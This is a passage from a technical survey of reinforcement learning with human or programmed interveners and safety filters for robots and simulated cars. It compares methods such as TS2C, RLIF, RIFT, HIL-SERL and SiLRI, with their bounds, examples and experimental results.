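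Success fell to 57% when simple rules replaced the probability gate and triggered a takeover whenever the car came too close to a vehicle or the road's edge. Removing the comparison term instead left success at 80%, close enough to the full method's rate that the term's contribution is uncertain. The expert's quality had a clearer effect. With experts that completed only 60% or 30% of their drives, training was more dangerous and the learners performed worse. Peng and colleagues suspect that a weak expert takes over erratically and disrupts exploration.

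The main drawback of an expert is that someone must first train it on the same task. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) avoids this with a guide trained to stay safe but not to do any particular task, so one guide can serve learners with different rewards. Like a filter's corrections, the guide's can therefore teach the learner how to stay safe but not how to do the task.

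### Choosing among several interveners

In *UniIntervene++* (October 2026), a successor to the risk-triggered system *UniIntervene*, the gate learns during training. It gives control of a robot arm, for a short stretch at a time, to one of three controllers: the learner, one that steers the gripper back to a point on a successful demonstration, or one that follows a coded plan, such as opening the gripper, realigning it and grasping again. The gate learns a Q-value for each choice from the task reward, minus penalties for using either form of help and for long stretches of control. A person can still take over in an emergency.

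A reliable coded plan could leave a learner that is still improving with too few chances to act, so the system regularly reserves periods in which only the learner acts. If the learner makes enough progress along the demonstrated path, the next periods are longer.

As with other robot gates, a takeover doesn't imply that the learner's proposed action was bad, and the training rule isn't based on that assumption. Assisted steps go into both the ordinary buffer and the demonstration buffer, and the learner trains on them by off-policy reinforcement learning, without a cloning loss.

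On five real tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, the trained policies succeeded in 89.7% of trials, against 83.7% for the best competing methods. People controlled 0.8% of the training steps, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL, a method in which a person makes the corrections. But the robot had help from some source for 56% of the steps, so total assistance hardly changed. Programs that someone had to write replaced most of the human help. Removing the coded plan reduced success to zero on both tasks where the researchers tested this. On those tasks, choosing among the controllers with fixed probabilities gave success rates of 75% and 80%, against 88% and 85% for the learned gate.

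### The filter as part of the environment

If the filter will always be there, the learner doesn't need to copy it. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, treat it as part of the world in which the learner acts. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the action that the filter executes when the learner proposes $a$. The learner then faces an environment with transitions and rewards

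$$P_\phi(s'\mid s,a)=P(s'\mid s,\phi(s,a)), \qquad r_\phi(s,a)=r(s,\phi(s,a)),$$

and any standard algorithm can train on the task reward alone.

They prove that this does not reduce long-run performance if the filter is perfect, meaning that it replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action alone. The best safe policy passes through the filter unchanged, so it is still available to the learner and earns the same return. Whatever the learner proposes, the executed actions are safe, so they can't earn more than the best safe policy. A learner that becomes optimal in the filtered environment is therefore as good as the best safe policy, provided it starts in safe states and the same filter stays in place at deployment.

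The substitute action can be any safe one. Full braking was a poor label, but using it as the backup here doesn't harm the final policy. If a throttle of 0.9 triggers braking and 0.5 doesn't, the learner learns from the reward to propose 0.5. The proof doesn't cover how long this takes.

In simulated navigation, Oh and colleagues tested a filter that allows a proposed action only after simulating a backup manoeuvre for it. They recorded no violations during training in five runs on each of two tasks, and the final policies earned at least as much reward as ones trained without a filter. A filter that relied on a learned safety value allowed some violations, but learned filters are often the only practical choice for complex robots. *FAITH* (2026) also trains through a learned filter without a safety term in the reward, and it acknowledges that its formal result doesn't guarantee the safety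 of the deployed controller.

Wu and colleagues applied the idea to four-legged robots that play a touchdown game, in which a robot loses if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In simulated matches between identical roles, policies trained with the filter won 76.5% of games, compared with 56.0% for the best alternative. The policies trained with the filter avoided violations in 90% of games, so the learned filter was not perfect. Against a human opponent, the real robot scored in seven of ten attacks and held the line in seven of ten defences. The strongest alternative scored in five and held in six, so the hardware trials only weakly support the ranking.

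Their comparison also includes policies that trained without a filter and were given one only at deployment. In the symmetric game, adding the filter raised these policies' safety by up to 22 percentage points and changed their win rates by at most 7. In a version with separate attackers and defenders, it cut the win rate of the best alternative from 68% to 46% without improving safety. A policy that has never experienced the filter can keep proposing actions that the filter blocks.

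Cloned policies have a related problem, since corrections can push them into states that the demonstrations don't cover. When Huang and colleagues placed an obstacle in a robot arm's usual path, adding a filter cut one model's success at putting a sponge in a basket from 30% to 5%, while another model's went from 35% to 40%. When trained on the same number of demonstrations but with more varied paths, both models succeeded in 65% to 75% of trials with the filter on. Each figure comes from 20 trials. Varied demonstrations may be an alternative to training through the filter when there is no reward.

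### Dependence on the filter and its removal

A learner trained with a filter may be unable to work without it. In the throttle example with projection, proposals of 0.5, 0.9 and 1 all produce the same movement and reward, so training does not favor 0.5. Without the filter, the car may enter the bend at full throttle.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured this dependence in simulation, with a drone that had to fly a figure of eight. To discourage unsafe proposals, they subtracted from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction. The highest possible return was 250.

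| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policy with the highest return under the filter was almost useless without it. With a weight of 10, the policy could fly the route without the filter, and its return was only slightly lower. However, every policy still broke the safety limits when it flew without the filter.

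A team may still have to remove the filter, because checking each action takes time and the filter may rely on a model or sensors that the finished system lacks. In these experiments, the filter made training steps about five times slower. Without the filter, the learner has to keep its own proposals within the limits, so imitation is still needed. Projected actions with a margin are the natural labels because they correct the proposal without teaching the learner to brake everywhere. If an expert is available, the expert's actions are even better labels.

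Even so, copying reduces violations but does not rule them out. Cao and Borrelli found that even their best racing policies broke the limits in 1% of episodes, and they recommend a filter at run time as a fallback. Training on demonstrations of safe behaviour does not replace such a filter either. When Huang and colleagues switched off the filter for policies trained on varied demonstrations, the share of collision-free trials fell from 100% to 80% or 65%, depending on the demonstrations, and to 50% or 35% with unfamiliar obstacles.

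It is unclear whether copying a filter's actions prepares a reinforcement learner for the filter's removal better than penalising corrections does. An off-policy learner can treat the filter as an expert by storing the executed action, but in their experiments Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used PPO, an on-policy algorithm that has to store the actions its policy proposed.

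## Whether the learner is limited by its intervener

Cloning brings a learner to about its intervener's level, and preference and proxy-value rules keep it close to the intervener's actions. EGPO trains on a task reward instead of copying actions, but its learner only matched its expert's success rate, and weaker experts produced weaker learners. The loss therefore can't fully explain the limit. The gate also matters, because it determines which of the learner's proposed actions the car ever carries out.

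### Comparing actions or comparing outcomes

Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, study this effect with trained policies as interveners, which they call teachers. They distinguish two kinds of gate. An action-based gate hands control to the teacher when the learner is unlikely to do what the teacher would do:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_h}\big[\log \pi_n(a\mid s)\big] < \tau .$$

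EGPO's gate is similar. A value-based gate hands over control only when the teacher expects to do better by more than a threshold:

$$V^{h}(s)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_n}\big[Q^{h}(s,a)\big] > \tau .$$

Here $V^h$ and $Q^h$ are the teacher's own state values and Q-values.

Suppose the car is behind a slow vehicle. The teacher always follows it, which is worth 10, although overtaking is worth 12. The value gate's threshold is 1.

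| Learner proposes | Value | Shortfall against following | Action gate | Value gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following | 10 | 0 | Silent | Silent |
| Overtaking | 12 | −2 | Takes over | Silent |
| Dropping further back | 9.5 | 0.5 | Takes over | Silent |
| Cutting in sharply | 4 | 6 | Takes over | Takes over |

With the action gate, the car never overtakes during training, so even a learner with a task reward gets no evidence that overtaking is worth 12. The value gate lets the car overtake and still prevents the dangerous manoeuvre, but it also tolerates small losses such as dropping back.

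The example assumes that the teacher can tell overtaking is worth 12, but $Q^h$ estimates the value of the learner's next action if the teacher drives from then on. Once the learner has pulled out, a teacher that always follows might brake and return to its lane, so the estimate for pulling out could be 9.2. The gate would still allow it, because the shortfall is below 1. If the estimate were 8.5, the gate would block the manoeuvre, although the learner could have completed it and earned 12. A value gate therefore lets the learner improve on the teacher only where the teacher's estimate for the first step is high enough.

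### What the bounds say

Xue and colleagues express the difference through the return $J$ of the behaviour policy, the mixture that generates the data. With the action gate,

$$J(\pi_h)-C\ \le\ J(\pi_b)\ \le\ J(\pi_h)+C,\qquad C=\frac{\sqrt2\,(1-\beta)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{H-\tau}.$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step, $H$ is the average entropy of the teacher's policy, and $\beta$ is a takeover rate that gives more weight to states where the two policies differ. The proof adds $H$ where it should subtract it, but correcting the sign leaves a bound of the same form. The data can't be much worse or much better than the teacher.

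With the value gate, only the lower limit remains:

$$J(\pi_b)\ \ge\ J(\pi_h)-\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}.$$

The reasoning is short. At a takeover step the car does what the teacher would do, so it loses nothing. At a silent step the gate has checked that the expected loss is at most $\tau$. Adding up these losses with discounting gives at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. Nothing in the argument limits how much the car can gain. (The paper also gives a tighter version that multiplies the allowance by $1-\beta$.)

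These results help explain the mechanism, but the bounds are loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a maximum reward of 1, $\beta = 0.05$ and a square-root term of 0.1, $C$ is about 1,340, while no policy can earn more than 100, so the bound does not prove that an action gate keeps the data near the teacher's level. The value gate's guarantee is also weak in practice, since the threshold of 1.2 used in the driving tests allows a loss of 120, six times the reward for reaching the destination. Xue and colleagues argue that their value gate has the better lower bound because $1-\gamma$ appears without the square, but the two thresholds are in different units, a log-probability and a return, so the formulas alone don't show which gate is safer.

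Both bounds describe the mixture, not the finished learner, which may do better or worse once it drives alone.

If the designers subtract a penalty for each safety violation from the reward, the value gate also limits violations during training. This limit loosens as the mixture earns more reward than the teacher. If the penalty for a collision is 3, an overtaking manoeuvre that earns 14 and causes one collision still has a net reward of 11, so the gate allows it. The designers have to set the penalty high enough that the gate blocks such manoeuvres.

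### Teacher-Student Shared Control

The method built on the value gate, Teacher-Student Shared Control (TS2C), begins with 50,000 steps in which the teacher drives with random noise added to its actions. The system uses these steps to train ten Q-networks to estimate the teacher's returns. The noise gives the networks data on actions the teacher would not choose, which they must later evaluate. During the learner's training, the teacher takes over if the networks' average estimate shows a shortfall above 1.2, or if their estimates vary too much, which suggests an unfamiliar situation.

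The learner trains with SAC on the task reward and has no cloning loss. The system subtracts 1 from the reward of the step before each takeover to discourage the learner from relying on the teacher. Xue and colleagues prove that fewer takeovers also bring the states in the data closer to those the learner would visit alone. They set the thresholds so that the teacher controls less than 5% of steps on average.

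They tested TS2C in MetaDrive with three teachers, saved at different stages of one training run. The learner trained on 100 road scenes and took its tests on 50 others. Xue and colleagues report the results as learning curves over four runs:

| Teacher | TS2C learner | EGPO and Importance Advising learners |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Converges within 200,000 steps | Closest to TS2C |
| Medium | Reaches about the same level | Held near the teacher's level |
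| Weak | Reaches about the same level | Held near the teacher's level |

Importance Advising is an older method in which the teacher takes over when its Q-values differ widely between actions, a sign that the choice matters. TS2C also had fewer crashes and road departures during training than either method. With the medium teacher, TS2C beat SAC and PPO trained without a teacher.

EGPO and TS2C differ in more than their gates, so comparing them does not isolate the gate's effect. In a more controlled test, the researchers changed only TS2C's gate, from a value gate to an action gate, and performance was poor. Removing the takeover penalty or the group of Q-networks also hurt performance, but the exact limit on disagreement among the Q-networks mattered little.

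How much an action gate restricts the learner depends on the teacher's randomness as well as its skill. EGPO did very badly with a teacher trained by SAC. That teacher was less random than one trained by PPO, so more of the learner's actions had a low probability under its policy and it kept taking over. However, EGPO was the best method on a simple pendulum task with a one-dimensional action, where the imperfect teacher's action was already close to the best one and keeping the learner near it did no harm. EGPO struggled on two simulated walking and hopping robots, where the best actions were further from the teacher's.

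TS2C needs a task reward both to estimate the teacher's returns and to train the learner. EGPO also has a task reward, so the reward alone doesn't explain TS2C's advantage. TS2C cannot compute its value gate without a reward, and Xue and colleagues name this dependence as the method's main limitation.

### Learning only from when takeovers happen

A human supervisor can judge outcomes without a written reward, and can often recognise bad driving without being able to drive well. RLIF, the method of Luo and colleagues, relies on that judgement. Its only reward is the same penalty TS2C uses, −1 on the step before a takeover, so it doesn't reward a clumsy correction just because the intervener made it.

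The highest possible value is therefore 0, which a policy earns by never causing a takeover. In the overtaking example, suppose a timid driver always follows slow vehicles but recognises when overtaking is safe and allows it. The driver takes over only when the car cuts in. RLIF assigns a value of −1 to cutting in and 0 to both overtaking and following. The driver's timidity no longer limits the learner, but the learner has no reason to prefer overtaking to following. It would prefer overtaking only if the driver also took over when the car stayed behind.

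A learner can learn the whole task from takeovers alone if the gate is strict enough. Luo and colleagues show this in a six-by-six grid where a hidden reward favours one route to the goal. A simulated supervisor objects when the learner's move is worse than the expert's. After 20 rounds, the learned policy followed the favoured route, even though the learner never received the reward. The experiment computed values exactly, so it tested the objective without the errors of a neural network.

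### Is RLIF at least as good as DAgger?

Luo and colleagues separate the expert who drives, $\pi_{\text{exp}}$, from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ whose values determine when to object. Let $V^*$ be the best possible return, $\delta$ the shortfall the gate tolerates, and $\epsilon$ the share of states in which the learner's action differs from the expert's or the reference's, whichever is larger. For a learner that is optimal at avoiding takeovers, they derive

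$$V^*-V_{\text{RLIF}}\ \le\ \min\big\{V^*-V_{\text{ref}},\ V^*-V_{\text{exp}}\big\}+\frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The argument resembles the one for TS2C's value gate. If the gate never objects, each step loses at most $\delta$ compared with the reference, and the losses add up. For DAgger, they give

$$V^*-V_{\text{DAgger}}\ \le\ V^*-V_{\text{exp}}+\frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the best return is 100, the reference earns 95, the expert earns 15 and the last term is 5, the RLIF learner falls short of the best return by at most 10 and the DAgger learner by at most 90. Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger.

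The conclusion doesn't follow, because it compares two upper limits. If one shortfall is at most 10 and the other is at most 90, the actual shortfalls could still be 8 and 3. The second bound also applies to RLIF, not cloning, because its proof again uses a policy that avoids takeovers and only replaces the reference's values with the expert's. The two bounds therefore compare RLIF under a well-informed gate with RLIF under a less informed one.

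Luo and colleagues support the inference with an example in which the bounds are exact. It has one state and two actions, a good one that earns 1 and a bad one that earns 0. A policy is the probability of choosing the good action. The printed example adds $\delta$ to the reference's probability where it must subtract it, but the example works once this is corrected. For instance, the reference could choose the good action with probability 0.9 and the expert with probability 0.3, with a tolerance of 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.99$.

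| Learner | Probability of the good action | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Best learner that causes no objection, under either gate | 1.0 | 0 |
| Worst such learner when the gate uses the reference | 0.8 | 20 |
| Exact copy of the expert | 0.3 | 70 |
| Worst such learner when the gate uses the expert's values | 0.2 | 80 |

The example shows that neither bound can be tightened in general. It supports the narrower claim that a better reference improves the worst case for a learner that avoids takeovers. It is also a counterexample to the broader claim, because if the reference is no better than the expert, RLIF may produce a learner with a shortfall of 80, while an exact copy of the expert has a shortfall of 70.

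The theory also assumes that the expert's own actions would not trigger the gate. Taken literally, this means the reference can outperform the expert by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 in this example, so the theory excludes cases where the reference is much better than the expert, which is where RLIF should be most useful. A bound that used only the reference would not need this assumption.

### The scores and the gate behind them

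In simulation, RLIF did improve greatly on weak experts. Luo and colleagues trained a robot hand to turn a pen (the Adroit pen task) and two robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker, to move forward. The pen scores are success rates in per cent, and for Hopper and Walker, 100 is the score of an optimal expert. In the "random" columns, takeovers happened at random times.

| Task | Expert's level | RLIF | RLIF, random | HG-DAgger | HG-DAgger, random |
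|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 110% | 109 | 94 | 80 | 87 |
| Hopper | 15% | 108 | 75 | 25 | 24 |
| Walker | 110% | 109 | 107 | 54 | 113 |
| Walker | 20% | 103 | 19 | 12 | 20 |
| Adroit pen | 90% | 88 | 43 | 73 | 74 |
| Adroit pen | 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |

A learner can end up far better than the policy that corrects it. On Hopper with the 15% expert, RLIF scored 108 and HG-DAgger scored 25. On the pen task with the 10% expert, RLIF scored 64 and HG-DAgger scored 29.

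But the weak expert was not the only source of information. The program that decided when to take over used a separate value function, $Q^{\text{ref}}$, which could be much better than the expert's own actions. It usually triggered a takeover when

$$Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a_{\text{exp}})>Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a_n)+\delta .$$

This corresponds to a poor driver with excellent judgement. Some people may be like that, but the experiment assumed it. When Luo and colleagues gave the 20% expert on the Walker task worse judgement, RLIF's score fell from 103 to 67 with a middling value function and to 34 with a poor one. Even at 34, the learner outperformed the expert, though by much less.

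HG-DAgger did not benefit from this judgement, because its expert took over whenever its action differed from the learner's by more than a set amount. The main comparison therefore changes both when the expert takes over and how the learner is trained. In the runs with random takeovers, neither method had well-informed interventions, though their takeover rates may have differed. Averaged over all expert levels, RLIF scored 35 on the pen task in these runs against 38 for HG-DAgger, and both scored 67 on Walker. RLIF kept a clear lead only on Hopper, with 91 against 51. Much of its advantage on the pen task and Walker in the main comparison seems to come from the expert's judgement about when to take over.

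Both methods also started with expert-quality demonstrations, 50 episodes for Hopper and the pen and ten for Walker. Cloning Hopper's demonstrations alone scored 65, while HG-DAgger scored 25, so copying the weak expert's corrections made the learner worse than having no corrections. RLIF could keep using the demonstrations without copying the corrections. The demonstrations contain no penalties, so under RLIF's reward no behaviour looks better than staying close to them. That may also explain how RLIF reached 75 on Hopper when random takeovers gave no information about the learner's mistakes.

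The demonstrations probably matter for another reason. The simulated gate compares the learner's action with the expert's, whereas the theorem's gate compares it with the reference's. In the overtaking example, the reference would overtake, which has a value of 12, and the expert would follow, which has a value of 10. With a tolerance of 1, following triggers a takeover under the theorem's gate but not under the simulated one. With a weak expert, the simulated gate therefore allows worse actions, so avoiding its takeovers doesn't by itself explain a score of 108.

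People often don't time their takeovers the way this gate does. When four people supervised simulated robots in a study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, RLIF failed to learn within the available steps.

### Avoiding takeovers without doing the task

The most basic objection to RLIF is that a policy can avoid takeovers without doing the task, and this applies even if the supervisor's judgement is perfect. In the example from Pronovost and colleagues, the lander that never landed was trained with RLIF.

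They describe the problem geometrically. A policy's occupancy measure lists the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. If the only decision is whether to overtake, follow or cut in, each policy's measure is three shares that add up to 1, such as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The measures of all possible policies fill a triangle whose corners are always overtaking, always following and always cutting in.

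If the supervisor stops the car whenever it takes over, the takeover rate is the third share, which is zero along the whole edge between always overtaking and always following. With more states and actions, the triangle becomes a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat sides. The takeover rate is a weighted sum of the shares, so the policies with the lowest rate form a face of the polytope. This face may be a corner, an edge or a flat side, or it is the whole shape if every policy has the same rate.

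How much the supervisor has taught the learner depends on how much the task return varies across that face. In the example, the return ranges from 10 to 12. If the supervisor also objected to following, only the corner for overtaking would remain, and avoiding takeovers would solve the task. For the lander, by contrast, the face includes both landing and hovering.

RLIF must still settle on one of the policies that avoid takeovers. Its underlying algorithm adds an entropy bonus, and Pronovost and colleagues prove that, as this bonus becomes small, RLIF picks the policy with the most varied actions of these. In the example, it would overtake half the time and follow the other half. For the lander, the bonus may favour staying high, where nearly any movement is allowed, over approaching the ground, where few movements are.

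No rule for choosing a policy from the face can solve this in general. For any rule that selects one policy from several, another policy from the same face does better on some task, so the missing information has to come from outside the takeovers.

### Choosing with a prior policy

Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), the method Pronovost and colleagues propose, takes that information from a prior policy $\pi_0$, such as one cloned from demonstrations. It maximises

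$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\,D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big]\Big),$$

where $\phi$ is the probability of a takeover and the second term is a penalty for departing from the prior. When $\omega$ is small, avoiding takeovers comes first, and the prior decides among the policies that remain.

For a single decision, the solution multiplies the prior's probability of each action by $e^{-\phi/\omega}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the prior gives overtaking a probability of 0.5, following 0.3 and cutting in 0.2. With a small $\omega$, the probability of cutting in falls almost to zero, and the other two become 0.625 and 0.375. RIFT's average return is then 11.25, compared with 11 for RLIF's even split. But RIFT does worse than RLIF if the prior favors following, which has the lower return. With prior probabilities of 0.2 for overtaking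 and 0.6 for following, RIFT overtakes only a quarter of the time and its average return is 10.5.

Pronovost and colleagues prove that RIFT's optimal policy causes no more takeovers than the prior, and fewer unless the prior already causes as few as possible. This does not guarantee that the policy improves at the task. RLIF lacks even the guarantee on takeovers if its entropy bonus is too large.

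In Pronovost and colleagues' experiments, a program ended the attempt with an emergency stop when the learner's action fell too far short of the optimal policy's. The priors were clones of that optimal policy with varying levels of skill. They ran RLIF as RIFT with $\omega$ set to 0. RIFT did better than RLIF on a lander, a running robot and a walking robot, especially when the program rarely stopped the learner and the prior was good. The running robot trained with RLIF avoided stops by bouncing up and down while moving slowly forward.

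The table shows how often the lander landed successfully when the supervision was faulty.

| Supervision | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate stops | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Stops 8 steps late | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Stops 32 steps late | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Supervisor misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| False stops in 60% of episodes | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| False stops in 99% of episodes | 0.59 | 0.61 |

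RIFT tolerated late and missed stops very well. Frequent false stops hurt it more because they ended attempts early, so the learner seldom saw the states near landing. RLIF's results varied widely between runs, as one would expect if its objective does not single out one policy.

These tests may understate how well RLIF performs in its original setting, where it also receives the intervener's actions and keeps demonstrations in its buffer. They also involved no human supervisors. They do show that avoiding objections can be a poor substitute for doing the task, even when a program issues them consistently.

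If the training algorithm treats an emergency stop as the true end of the task, the learner loses all the value it could have collected afterwards, which acts as an extra penalty. In one test without the explicit penalty, the learner should have stayed close to its prior, but it learned to avoid stops anyway and its success rate collapsed. RIFT therefore keeps the value of the next state in its update even though the episode ends there.

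RIFT's learner can acquire behaviour that neither its prior policy nor the expert showed it. In some tests, the supervisor objected to descent speeds that the expert itself used. The lander then came down more slowly than either policy and sometimes circled back for a second attempt after a failed landing.

A supervisor's objections and a prior can both fail to correct the same mistake. When the supervisor judged only the lander's horizontal movement, some RIFT policies crashed into the ground, which that supervisor never penalised. Pronovost and colleagues also trained a prior only on the stop signal. It landed in nearly half its attempts, and RIFT barely changed that figure because the prior added no information about landing beyond what the stops had already supplied.

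## Adding a task reward to takeover data

A learner trained only to avoid takeovers may never finish its task, and one that copies the takeover actions also copies the intervener's detours. A reward for task success lets the learner compare the takeover action with other actions and switch when one works better. Methods that use such a reward differ in how strongly they still favour an action because a person chose it.

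### Takeovers as ordinary experience

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system for training real robot arms. Its training rule does not favour human actions. The operator first steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier trained on these examples then gives a positive reward when the task is complete and 0 at every other step.

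The system keeps two buffers, the first of which starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations. Takeover steps go into both buffers, while the learner's own steps go only into the second. Each training batch draws equally from the two, so takeover steps make up a larger share of the training batches than of the collected data.

For each takeover step, HIL-SERL stores the state, the person's action, the reward and the next state, but not the action the learner proposed. It doesn't mark the proposed action as rejected, lower its value or rank it below the person's action. The proposed action's Q-value changes only through what the learner experiences when it executes that action, or a similar one, in a similar state.

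There is no cloning loss either. The policy maximises the Q-value plus an entropy bonus, so it adopts a takeover action only if that action has a high estimated value. Suppose the car from the running example earns a reward of 1 at its destination and $\gamma$ is 0.99. If the driver's swerve in the bend leads there in 60 steps, its value is 0.55. A gentle left that leads there in 50 steps has a value of 0.61, so a learner that has tried both can learn to choose the gentle left over the swerve.

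If the driver never lets the car try the hard right, the Q-value of that action remains an untested estimate. This is one reason to let the car make some harmless mistakes. Luo and colleagues found that the policy improved faster when operators made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

They also warn operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, because this inflates the Q-values, especially early in training, and can make learning unstable. They don't explain the mechanism, but if a person rescues nearly every episode, the data contain few failures that could correct an overestimate.

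In the main experiment, HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials on each of twelve tasks. Most policies took 1 to 2.5 hours to train, though the one for fitting a timing belt took 6. The table compares HIL-SERL on some of these tasks with HG-DAgger, which was trained on the same number of episodes and a comparable number of takeovers.

| Task | HG-DAgger success | HIL-SERL success | HG-DAgger time | HIL-SERL time |
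|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Handing over an object | 79% | 100% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Inserting a memory card | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Fitting a timing belt | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

The imitation policies succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average across all twelve tasks. Two of the tasks involve fast movements, such as whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, where takeovers are impractical and the comparison policy was cloned from demonstrations. On the other ten tasks, which used HG-DAgger, the average was 54%. HIL-SERL was also 1.8 times as fast on average. This would be expected, because a discounted reward favors finishing sooner and cloning cannot shorten the movements it copies.

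Takeovers were still necessary with the reward. When Luo and colleagues replaced the corrections with more demonstrations, for a total of 200, success fell to 48% on the memory card task and 0% on the dashboard task. Without demonstrations or corrections, the learner failed completely on all three tasks they tested.

They argue that a learner does better when nothing ties its actions to the human data, but their evidence is mixed. DAPG, which uses a reward but also pulls the policy towards 200 demonstrations, reached 8% success on the memory card task and 18% on the dashboard task. HIL-SERL without corrections, the fair comparison, did better on the memory card but worse on the dashboard.

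### Staying close where people are consistent

SiLRI, the method in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, makes the learner follow the human data in states where operators act consistently and lets it depart from that data elsewhere, on the assumption that consistent actions are more likely to be worth following. In 20 demonstrations of hanging a Chinese knot (a decorative cord) on a hook, operators acted consistently when picking up the knot, but their actions varied much more where the task required precision.

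It fits a bell curve to the actions in the demonstrations and takeovers, with a mean $\mu_\beta(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_\beta(s)$ that depend on the state. The policy then maximises the task return subject to

$$\|\pi(s)-\mu_\beta(s)\|\le\kappa\,\sigma_\beta(s)\quad\text{for every state } s,$$

where $\kappa$ sets how tight the limit is. To enforce the limit, a separate network outputs a multiplier $\lambda(s)$, the price of departing from the human mean in that state. The policy minimises

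$$\frac{1}{\lambda(s)+1}\Big[-Q(s,\pi(s))+\lambda(s)\,\|\pi(s)-\mu_\beta(s)\|^2\Big].$$

A large multiplier makes this almost pure cloning, and a multiplier of 0 leaves only the Q-value. In training, the multiplier rises while

$$\|\pi(s)-\mu_\beta(s)\|^2>\kappa\,\sigma_\beta(s)+0.1$$

and falls towards 0 otherwise. Here $\sigma_\beta$ is the average over the action's dimensions and $\kappa$ the number of dimensions, so their product is the sum of the standard deviations. This working rule compares a squared distance with a standard deviation, so it only approximates the stated constraint.

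Suppose drivers in the bend steer at −0.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and all use the same throttle, which gives a limit of 0.14. If the learner steers gently left at −0.2, its squared distance from the drivers' average is 0.16. This exceeds the limit, so the multiplier rises and pushes the learner's steering towards theirs. If the drivers' steering had a standard deviation of 0.3, the limit would be 0.4 and the learner could keep steering at −0.2.

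The multiplier $\lambda$ also determines how far the policy moves from the steering with the highest Q-value. If that steering is −0.2 and the Q-value falls with the squared distance from it, the loss is lowest at −0.40 when $\lambda$ is 1 and at −0.29 when $\lambda$ is 0.3. These multipliers are realistic, since on a cabinet-opening task the average multiplier rose above 1 early in training and later settled at around 0.3.

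The rule can also handle the stopped car that half the drivers pass on the left and half on the right. Their mean is straight ahead, but a standard deviation of 0.6 gives a limit of 0.7, and passing on either side has a squared distance from the mean of only 0.36. The multiplier therefore falls, and the reward determines the car's action. Until it has fallen, the cloning term still pulls the car towards the obstacle. The rule protects less against bad habits that drivers share, because if they all brake needlessly in the same place, the small standard deviation keeps the learner braking there too.

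SiLRI takes its buffers from HIL-SERL and likewise stores no proposed action at a takeover. It was tested on eight tasks with two robot arms, with a reward of 10 for success and −0.05 for every other step. SiLRI reached 90% success 18 minutes sooner than HIL-SERL, in at most half the time. The table gives success rates on four of the tasks after training, first under normal conditions and then when the researchers moved the object during the attempt. Each method had 15 trials per task.

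| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | HG-DAgger, disturbed | HIL-SERL, disturbed | SiLRI, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a bin | 93% | 93% | 100% | 7% | 33% | 93% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 53% | 27% | 67% | 27% | 20% | 47% |
| Hanging the knot | 53% | 0% | 100% | 27% | 0% | 53% |
| Picking up a spoon | 87% | 47% | 87% | 27% | 27% | 80% |

The benefit of the reward is clearest on the knot task. HG-DAgger generally led the reinforcement-learning methods for the first ten minutes of training, but on this task its success rate fell to 40% as more clumsy takeovers entered its data. SiLRI's success rate was steady at 100% after an hour. HIL-SERL never completed the task alone, although it had solved every task in its own paper. The larger workspace probably explains much of the difference. Objects could move by up to 30 centimetres and rotate freely, compared with less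 than 10 centimetres of movement in earlier experiments, so a learner without a cloning term had far more to explore.

The policy trained with SiLRI also became faster than the operators who intervened. On the bin and USB insertion tasks, it needed fewer steps than the operators had averaged in their 20 successful demonstrations.

The researchers tested the method on the bin task with parts removed or changed. Without the Q-value term, success dropped sharply. Without the cloning term, the learner reached the same level about 13 minutes later. With the adjustable multiplier fixed at 0.5, it learned quickly but got worse when more poor takeovers came in.

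A further test compared a skilled operator, who needed 99 steps to push the T-shaped block into place, with an unskilled one, who needed 125. SiLRI's success rate stayed at around 74% in the last ten minutes of training. HG-DAgger averaged 63% at the end, and the lower end of its confidence range was 40%. With one run per operator, this is only weak evidence that SiLRI depends less on operator skill than HG-DAgger does.

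### A bonus for takeover steps

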